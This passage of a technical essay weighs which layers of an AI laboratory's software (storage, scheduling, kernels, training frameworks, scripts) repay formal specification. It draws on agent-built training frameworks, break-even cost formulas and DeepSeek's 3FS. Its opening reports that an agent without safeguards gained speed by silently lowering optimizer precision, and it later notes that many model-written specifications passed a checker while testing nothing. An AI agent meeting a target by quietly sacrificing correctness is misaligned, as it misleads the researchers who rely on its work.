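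He and colleagues also tested the procedure with parts removed. Without any of ForgeTrain's controls, an agent gained speed by storing the optimizer's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. Plumbline's developers found a fault of this kind in which most of the sampled weights stopped updating. When the researchers kept the intermediate targets but removed the quality criterion, the agent still treated exact agreement as a rule. It considered reordering additions too risky and got no further than about 37 percent of the hardware's peak speed, compared with 46.1 percent under the full procedure. A specification that is too strict can therefore make code much slower, even when every result is correct.

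Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into the model's own calculations. In seven combinations of model and hardware, the new frameworks achieved 4.7 to 33.2 percent higher utilisation, in relative terms, than the trusted ones. The largest gain was from 23.0 to 30.6 percent utilisation, for a model with only 130 million parameters.

He and colleagues validated three frameworks in long training runs:

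| Model and hardware | Utilisation, trusted and new | Relative gain | Part of training covered | Average benchmark difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM4 0.5B, 16 NVIDIA H100s | 40.3% and 41.7% | 3.4% | Last phase of pretraining | +0.68 points |
| MiniCPM5 1B, 32 Huawei Ascend 910s | 33.6% and 37.0% | 10.1% | Last phase of pretraining | −0.68 points |
| MiniCPM5 130M, 2 Huawei Ascend 910s | 23.0% and 24.9% | 8.3% | All phases, including fine-tuning | +0.93 points |

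The validated frameworks had smaller gains than the headline figures. For the 130-million-parameter model, the version that went through a full training run gained 24.9 percent, not the headline 30.6 percent. The faster versions may train just as well, but the long runs don't show it. Differences on individual benchmarks were also larger than the averages show. The new 1B model scored 4.7 points lower on one reasoning benchmark and 3.5 points higher on a programming benchmark. One training run on each side is not enough to tell whether such differences are due to chance.

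The agents needed about ten hours to overtake Megatron-LM on the 0.5B model, and two to three more days to reach the final speed. A laboratory could easily wait that long before a training run lasting months. But He and colleagues have not tried ForgeTrain on large models, and they say that long-term maintenance of the new frameworks is untested. A team that changes its model every week has to either maintain code that no person wrote or start again.

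### When the trusted framework is wrong or missing

If a new framework must agree exactly with a trusted one, it must also copy the trusted framework's bugs. Trials of TTrace showed that Megatron-LM has had silent bugs. If agents had built a framework to match an affected version in an affected configuration, the first stage would have required them to reproduce the bug, and a correct implementation would have failed.

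The second stage allows a correct implementation again, but it may also let new bugs through. In ForgeTrain's run of the 130-million-parameter model, the final losses of the two frameworks differed by about 1.9 percent, which He and colleagues counted as equal quality. A comparison that loose could miss a fault like BLOOM's, which raised the loss of a small model by only 1.14 percent after 2,000 steps. The final losses in the 1-billion-parameter comparison were much closer, at 1.3227 and 1.3226. ForgeTrain also monitors the size of the gradients, which reacts to numerical errors sooner than the loss does.

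A second trusted framework would help only if it was independent of the first. MindSpeed, the reference for the 1B model on Huawei's chips, runs on top of Megatron Core, so the two could share a bug. The 1B model's own published code, running on a single device, is a better check. Some properties can be checked without another program. For example, checking that copied weights agree would have exposed BLOOM's fault even if every available framework had contained it.

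For a new method, agents could treat the researcher's own slow, simple version as the trusted one and produce a fast framework from it, within a tolerance for rounding. The researcher can partly check the simple version too. For a new loss function L, the gradient with respect to a weight w should be close to

(L(w + h) − L(w − h)) / 2h

for a small step h. This catches a gradient that doesn't belong to the loss that the researcher programmed. It can't catch a loss function that differs from the one the researcher had in mind.

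## Which layers repay a specification

A researcher might spend a day writing a slow, simple version of a new loss function. Whether this is worth doing depends on how long the code will last, how often the loss function will change and how much harm a mistake could do. The same three factors matter for every layer of a laboratory's software, and a short calculation can use them to compare the layers.

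### A break-even calculation

Suppose a team spends C days writing a specification and connecting it to the code. The interface then changes r times a month, and each change takes m days of upkeep. The checks catch b errors a month, each of which would have cost the team d days, with any wasted computing converted into days of an engineer's pay. After t months, the team has spent C + rmt days and saved bdt days. These are equal when

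t = C / (bd − rm).

If rm is at least bd, upkeep uses up all the savings and the team never recovers C. Otherwise, the team recovers C only if the software lasts at least t months.

The two examples below are illustrative, and an asterisk marks each assumed number. The only measured input is ShardStore's 21 expert-months, converted to days at an assumed 20 working days a month. For the script, a change in what the researcher wants to compute counts as an interface change.

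| | Storage layer | Experiment script |
|---|---|---|
| First cost, C | 420 days | 16 hours* |
| Interface changes a month, r | 0.25* | 4* |
| Upkeep for each change, m | 20 days* | 4 hours* |
| Errors caught a month, b | 1* | 0.5* |
| Cost of each error, d | 40 days* | 24 hours* |
| Monthly savings minus upkeep | 40 − 5 = 35 days | 12 − 16 = −4 hours |
| Time to repay | 12 months | Never |

Storage software usually lasts for years, so a specification that saves as much time as it took to write within 12 months is worthwhile. The script's specification takes only two days to write, but the researcher changes the script's purpose every week, and updating the specification takes more time than it saves by catching errors. If the purpose never changed, the specification would make up for the time spent writing it in about six weeks, but many scripts don't last that long.

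The formula includes no upkeep for code changes, which is reasonable when a specification describes only results. Trace validation also needs upkeep when engineers rearrange the logged steps, so r should include those changes too. Upkeep can be frequent even for a stable product. Cedar's engineers made 152 commits to their test generator in 41 months, or 3.7 a month, which is close to the rate assumed for the script. Time spent on false alarms should also count as upkeep.

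### If writing were ten times cheaper

Language models mainly reduce the effort of writing specifications. In the slides *The AI Revolution in TLA+ Modeling*, Huang (2025) describes an engineer at Azure Storage, Microsoft's cloud storage service, who had only watched training videos before she wrote her first production TLA+ specification in five hours with two AI assistants. Huang's own first specification took him a month, or about thirty times as many working hours, but the comparison involves two people and probably two different systems. The newsletter Computer Things also reports large benefits from using Claude 3.7 to help people who are new to TLA+. Cheng and colleagues had agents specify and check whole systems for a median of $57 each. A tenfold reduction in writing effort is therefore a plausible assumption.

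A person still has to review whether each property matches what the engineers meant. In TLA+-Bench, 18 of the 30 specifications that the model checker accepted tested nothing about the system's behaviour. The next table therefore splits C and m into writing and review, in that order, and reduces only the writing figures.

| | Storage, as before | Storage, cheaper writing | Script, as before | Script, cheaper writing |
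|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cost | 340* + 80* = 420 days | 34 + 80 = 114 days | 12* + 4* = 16 hours | 1.2 + 4 = 5.2 hours |
| Upkeep for each change | 15* + 5* = 20 days | 1.5 + 5 = 6.5 days | 2.5* + 1.5* = 4 hours | 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75 hours |
| Monthly savings minus upkeep | 35 days | 38.4 days | −4 hours | 5 hours |
| Time to repay | 12 months | 3 months | Never | Just over a month |

Storage was already worth specifying and still is. The script, which was never worth specifying before, now is if it lasts longer than a month. That includes a script that becomes the basis for three months of experiments, but not one that a researcher deletes after two weeks.

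Review now accounts for six of the script's seven hours of monthly upkeep. If each review took three hours instead of one and a half, reviews would take 12 hours a month, as much time as the errors do, and the specification would never save time overall, even if writing it took none. Researchers would therefore benefit most from a few short properties that they can read in minutes, for example that a set of probabilities adds up to one.

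Review might also take longer with agents, because they write more than a person would and their mistakes can be hard to spot. If review of the storage specification took three times as long, the specification would break even after about eight months instead of three, which is still well within the life of most storage software.

### Are the error costs just guesses?

One objection is that nobody knows d, so the calculation only turns a guess about errors into a guess about months. Rearranging the formula reduces the problem. If the software will last L months, the specification is worth writing when each error costs at least

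d = (rm + C/L) / b.

With the original writing time and a life of 60 months*, this threshold is 12 days for the storage layer. A manager therefore needs to know only whether a storage error would take more than 12 days of work, not whether it would take 40 or 80. For a script that lasts one month* and needs less writing time, the threshold is 24.4 hours. The assumed figure was 24 hours, so a slightly higher guess would reverse the result for the script.

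The number of errors the checks will catch is also uncertain. A new set of checks may find many old bugs at first and fewer later. If the storage checks caught one error every two months instead of one a month, they would take 28 months to save as much work as went into them.

The payback is harder to estimate for rare, expensive errors. The fault in BLOOM's training affected up to 92,160 GPU-hours. At $2* per GPU-hour and $1,000* per engineer-day, those hours are worth about 184 engineer-days. If a laboratory had one such error every two years*, it would lose an average of 7.7 engineer-days a month. A check on copied weights that took five days* to write and one day* a month to maintain would then recover its cost in under a month. If such errors occurred only once in twenty years, the same check would cost more than it saved. Few teams have trained enough large models to know which rate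 is more realistic, so a laboratory might reasonably add the check as insurance.

The formula also can't measure the harm done by a false research conclusion, as when a bug leads a laboratory to abandon a good idea. The case for checking shared software is therefore stronger than it appears from the formula alone.

### What if the main benefit is thinking?

Another objection is that engineers often learn the most while writing a specification, before running any check. The TLA⁺ Foundation's *Industrial Use of TLA⁺* quotes engineers from Cosmos DB, a Microsoft database, who found a critical bug while writing a TLA⁺ specification of a new feature and corrected it before writing any code. Brooker and Desai argue that writing a protocol down formally leads to deeper insight into its structure, and that this is one reason teams using formal methods often find optimisations like Aurora's faster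 commit protocol.

The formula can include this benefit as a single saving, I, at the start:

t = (C − I) / (bd − rm).

If I is larger than C, writing the specification has saved more time than it took, even before anyone uses it to check code. The team can then delete it instead of maintaining it. This could justify specifying some experiments. Suppose a researcher spends 16 hours defining a new loss function precisely and notices that the idea makes no sense, which saves 24 hours of work on the experiment. The researcher has saved eight hours overall, even though nobody used the specification to find a bug.

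A careful description in English might provide much of the same benefit for less work, but it can miss errors that a model checker catches. Tim Rath had already written informal proofs of DynamoDB's design when the TLA+ model checker found a way for it to lose data.

Delegating the writing to an agent probably reduces I as well as C. In the script example, delegating saves 10.8 hours at the start, so the researcher should write the specification by hand if the extra understanding is worth more than that. Reading an agent's work may preserve some of the benefit. *Lamport Agent* (2025) describes an agent that explains how a system works normally, then how it handles failures, and then lists the properties the system should have. An engineer can stop there and use the results just to understand the code. No one seems to have measured how much understanding people gain this way compared with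 writing the specification themselves.

Including I favours specifying new designs, where engineers have the most to discover. It adds little for all-reduce, whose definition engineers already understand, but a specification of all-reduce needs almost no upkeep.

### Access control

A laboratory changes its access rules whenever people join, leave or start new projects. Its most important prohibitions change much less often, so they can serve as the specification. For example, no ordinary experiment may read the weights of an unreleased model. A test can generate random people, programs and requests and check that the rules never allow a prohibited request.

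The laboratory doesn't have to write its own engine for evaluating the rules. AWS introduced Cedar in 2023 and, as Brooker and Desai explain, published the model and test procedures along with the engine so users can check the work. Adopting such an engine saves the laboratory most of C. But it doesn't show that the laboratory's own rules are right, because a verified engine will still apply a rule that gives the wrong person access.

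The break-even formula is a poor guide here because a laboratory might have no serious access error for many years and then lose weights that it can't get back. A full proof is easiest to justify for this layer.

### Storage and checkpoints

Programs use files through a few operations, such as opening, reading and writing, which became part of the POSIX standard in 1988. The software behind these operations has changed a great deal. For example, the code of the Linux file system ext4 nearly doubled in size between 2006 and 2011, while programs continued to open and read files in the same way. Bugs still appear in mature systems, and people reported 110 in Btrfs, another Linux file system, in 2020, more than a decade after its design.

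An old interface can still be imprecise. Bornholt and colleagues describe the POSIX standard for file systems as imprecise prose that is difficult to test against. A laboratory would have to decide what its own file system guarantees, especially when several machines use a file at once. For simpler cases, a test can make the same calls to the new file system and to an ordinary local one and compare the results.

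How much compute an error wastes depends on whether anyone notices it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, has described saving a checkpoint every five minutes. If a run on 10,000 GPUs loses the latest checkpoint and must repeat five minutes of work, it wastes about 830 GPU-hours. A checkpoint that loads normally but contains wrong values can waste much more. All five problems that Plumbline's developers found in resumed runs were silent.

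Saving a checkpoint also requires coordination, because every machine has to save its part of the state from the same training step. *Using TLA⁺ at Work* (2023) describes a similar problem at Microsoft, where an engineer designed a system for coordinating snapshots of the database behind Azure DNS. When he tried to add an optimisation, he used TLA+ and found a bug that took 12 steps to occur, which he thought ordinary testing would have missed. A laboratory could use TLA+ or P to check the design of its checkpointing system.

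Code that reads checkpoints can have its own specification. ShardStore's team treated everything on disk as potentially corrupted. They used a tool called Crux to prove that the code that reads it could not crash on any input up to a certain size, and tested larger inputs at random. The same checks would be useful for checkpoints, but a crash is less dangerous than resuming with the wrong state, so a laboratory would also want Plumbline's comparison of the saved and resumed states.

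A bug in Azure Storage is further evidence that storage protocols are worth specifying. Huang reports that a specification, which an AI assistant wrote from the production code, exposed a race that could lose data and involved a deletion sent by a former leader. *ai revolution in distributed systems* (2025), a blog post about what appears to be the same bug, adds that code reviews and extensive testing had missed it.

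### What DeepSeek specified

DeepSeek has specified part of its Fire-Flyer File System, or 3FS, in the P language, and the specifications are in the system's public repository. 3FS stores training data and checkpoints, as well as intermediate results that speed up the use of finished models. According to ITC.ua (2025), DeepSeek reported that 3FS read data at 6.6 terabytes a second while training tasks ran in the background.

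An automatic count in *deepseek-ai / 3FS*, dated 3 May 2025, lists 2,400 lines in 16 P files and 96,975 lines of production code, so the specifications are about 2.5 percent the size of that code. ShardStore's reference models were about 1 percent, but the checks that used them brought the total to 20 percent.

The P files cover two parts of 3FS. One is the protocol that keeps several copies of the data consistent. Its specification requires, among other things, that every write finishes, version numbers increase and all copies receive the new data. The other is the network connection through which machines read and write each other's memory. Its specification requires the software to process all waiting data, keep its buffers within their limits and never send the same data twice.

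The copies form a chain of machines. A write enters at the first machine and travels to the last, and each machine marks the new version as uncommitted until the last one has committed it. The confirmation then travels back along the chain. Reading works roughly like this:

```
to read an object from any machine in the chain:
    if the machine has no uncommitted version of the object:
        return its own version
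    otherwise:
        get the latest version from the last machine in the chain
```

When data is replicated along a chain of machines, letting every machine serve reads helps when thousands of GPUs need data at once. Each read must return the most recent committed write, which is simple to state but hard to guarantee when machines fail. For example, a machine in the middle of the chain may stop and another has to take its place. A model checker can try such failures at every step.

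DeepSeek's choice fits the break-even calculation well. The README in *Fire-Flyer File System* describes the file interface as "well known and used everywhere", so DeepSeek can rewrite the system behind it without changing what users expect. The protocol can also outlast many changes to the code. But a line count doesn't measure how long the specifications took to write or how many bugs they exposed. DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier checkpoint because of a training failure while training its V3 model, but there is no way to tell whether the P specifications contributed.

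DeepSeek's P models describe the design of 3FS, whereas the agent in *Lamport Agent* started from the code. The agent produced seven properties that must always hold and one that must eventually become true, then wrote a TLA+ specification. The post doesn't report whether 3FS satisfied these properties. Comparing the agent's specification with DeepSeek's P models would be a good test, because any difference could be a mistake by the agent, a mistake in the code or a deliberate departure from the design.

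3FS also shows how an implementation detail can become part of an interface. Its developers had used a standard C++ function for shuffling, but different versions of the compiler can shuffle in different orders, so programs built with one version may be incompatible with programs built with another. According to the README, operators must now choose a shuffling method when they set up a cluster and keep it for every later build. A test that ran old and new builds together might have exposed the problem, which a specification of reading and writing files would not cover.

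The example shows that at least one AI laboratory thought such specifications were worth writing, but not how common the practice is. Laboratories have little reason to publish specifications of private software, and public lists of users are incomplete. P's *Case Studies*, for instance, include projects at AWS, Microsoft and Berkeley but not 3FS. Some Anthropic employees helped build the agent that writes property-based tests for Python, but the published trial used public packages, so it doesn't show how Anthropic checks its own training code.

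### Job scheduling

Slurm and Kubernetes, two widely used systems for assigning work to machines, are both more than a decade old. Their basic service, providing the number of machines a user asks for, is stable. A laboratory's priorities are much less stable. Each month, managers may change which team gets GPUs first, and there is no trusted reference for the right choice.

A useful specification would cover the rules that every scheduling policy should obey and leave out the priorities. The scheduler should never give one GPU to two jobs that both need all of it, and a restarted job should continue from its latest complete checkpoint. Most failures here are visible because jobs stop or machines sit idle, but they can still waste a lot of computing when they affect thousands of GPUs at once.

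The hard part of a scheduler is handling failures. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study of distributed systems in which 92 percent of catastrophic failures came from mishandling errors that should not have been fatal. They recommend deterministic simulation, in which the real software runs on a single thread while the test controls the clock, the order of messages and every failure. A laboratory could simulate a thousand machines this way, make several fail during a restart and replay the exact sequence when it finds a bug. The specification only has to list the rules, so it should need little upkeep when the priorities change.

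### Communication, compilers and kernels

All-reduce is older than modern AI training. By 1994 it was already part of MPI, a standard for communication between the processors of large computers. New algorithms haven't changed the definition of the sum, so the specification needs almost no upkeep and the formula reduces to C divided by bd. If a test suite takes ten days to write, it is worthwhile once it catches errors that would have wasted ten days. A single error in a large run could waste far more time than that, because an all-reduce that leaves out one machine's numbers can silently affect every copy of the model.

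Property-based tests with whole-number and fractional inputs are enough to check a library's results. Its internal protocol, like the network connection in 3FS, may also need model checking, because machines can end up waiting for one another forever.

Matrix multiplication has had a standard interface for scientific software since 1990. The trusted reference is the same calculation in higher precision or, for a compiler, the program before compilation. Each rewrite for a new chip can reuse the same tests, so the team incurs C only once. This supports specifying short-lived kernel code, at least for established operations.

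Errors in kernels are often small and silent, and the main work in checking a kernel is choosing a tolerance. A new number format may require a new tolerance even when the operation stays the same, so r isn't zero. Specifying a new operation is harder to justify, since a researcher may change its definition every week. A simple version and a set of tests are worth writing once someone begins to optimise the kernel for a larger run, because the researcher has usually settled on a definition by then.

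### The training framework and the data pipeline

Megatron Core gets a new version every nine or ten weeks. Even if every version required changes to a specification, r would be only about 0.45 changes a month. If each change took three days*, upkeep would be 1.4 days a month, and the checks would have to prevent errors worth at least that much. Preventing one fault like BLOOM's every two years would be worth more than five times as much. The interfaces of a laboratory's internal framework may change faster. At ten times the rate, upkeep would be about 14 days a month, and the specification might not be worth maintaining.

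Whether a layer is worth specifying therefore depends on what the specification describes. One that details how the framework splits each layer would need frequent changes, whereas a comparison with the same model on one GPU, as in TTrace, would need only new annotations. AWS used the same idea for its Aurora Limitless database, which divides data among several machines. Brooker and Desai describe how engineers generated many random tables and queries and compared the results with those of a version that kept all the data together. Both comparisons work because dividing the computation or the data should not change the result.

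The data pipeline usually has no public standard, and every laboratory designs its own. Some requirements are still very stable. For example, packing must not lose or repeat text, and the order of the data must not depend on the number of machines. Mistakes here are rarely visible, as Plumbline's trials showed.

The choice of which text to include is different, because it is often the subject of the research. If a researcher asks for 20 percent of the batches to contain computer code, a specification can require that, but it can't establish that 20 percent is a good choice. The number may also change with the next experiment, so the pipeline's specification should read it from the experiment's settings. The specification then doesn't need to be edited each time the number changes.

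### Training loops and experiment scripts

Researchers often copy a training loop from one experiment to the next and edit it. The loop as a whole has no stable interface, but most versions share a few properties, such as clearing old gradients and resuming from exactly the saved state. If a laboratory maintains checks of these properties centrally, it can spread the work over hundreds of experiments. Writing them anew for each experiment would probably not be worth the effort.

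Most experiment scripts don't justify a specification of their own. An agent can write a few tests with little effort, but whether they are worthwhile depends mainly on the review time in the script example.

The verdict should change when other people begin to rely on the script. If the settings of a long training run will depend on its result, a mistake wastes far more than the 24 hours assumed above. The researcher already knows exactly which result to check and doesn't expect to change it before the decision. Writing a second version of the script independently is then reasonable, even if the researcher deletes it a week later.

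### Verdicts by layer

| Layer | Age and stability of the interface | Trusted reference | Cost of an error | Suitable method | Worth specifying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Cedar dates from 2023; the main prohibitions rarely change | The prohibitions | Possibly irreversible | Proof of the engine, random tests of the rules | Yes |
| Storage and checkpoints | File operations standard since 1988 | A hash table or local file system | Minutes of computing if visible, much more if silent | P or TLA+ for protocols, a reference model for code | Yes |
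| Job scheduling | Over a decade for basic requests; priorities change often | None for priorities | Idle machines, usually visible | Deterministic simulation with failures | Yes, for a few fixed rules |
| Communication | All-reduce standard since 1994 | The defined sum | Can silently affect the whole model | Property-based tests, model checking for deadlocks | Yes, and at little cost |
| Compilers and kernels | Matrix multiplication standard since 1990; new operations unstable | Higher-precision or uncompiled calculation | Often small and silent | Property-based tests with justified tolerances | Yes, for established operations |
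| Parallel training framework | New Megatron Core version every nine or ten weeks | The same model on one GPU | Possibly days of a large run | Comparison of split and unsplit models | Yes, for results but not for the method of splitting |
| Data pipeline | Internal to each laboratory | The official text format or a numbered sequence | Usually silent | Checks for lost, repeated or reordered text | Yes, except for the choice of text |
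| Training loop | Edited for each experiment, with a few lasting properties | A recalculated update or an uninterrupted run | Often silent | Shared checks of general properties | Yes, if many experiments share the checks |
| Experiment scripts | Often weeks or less | Usually none | From a few hours to a wrong decision | Short generated tests, or a second version before a major decision | Usually no |
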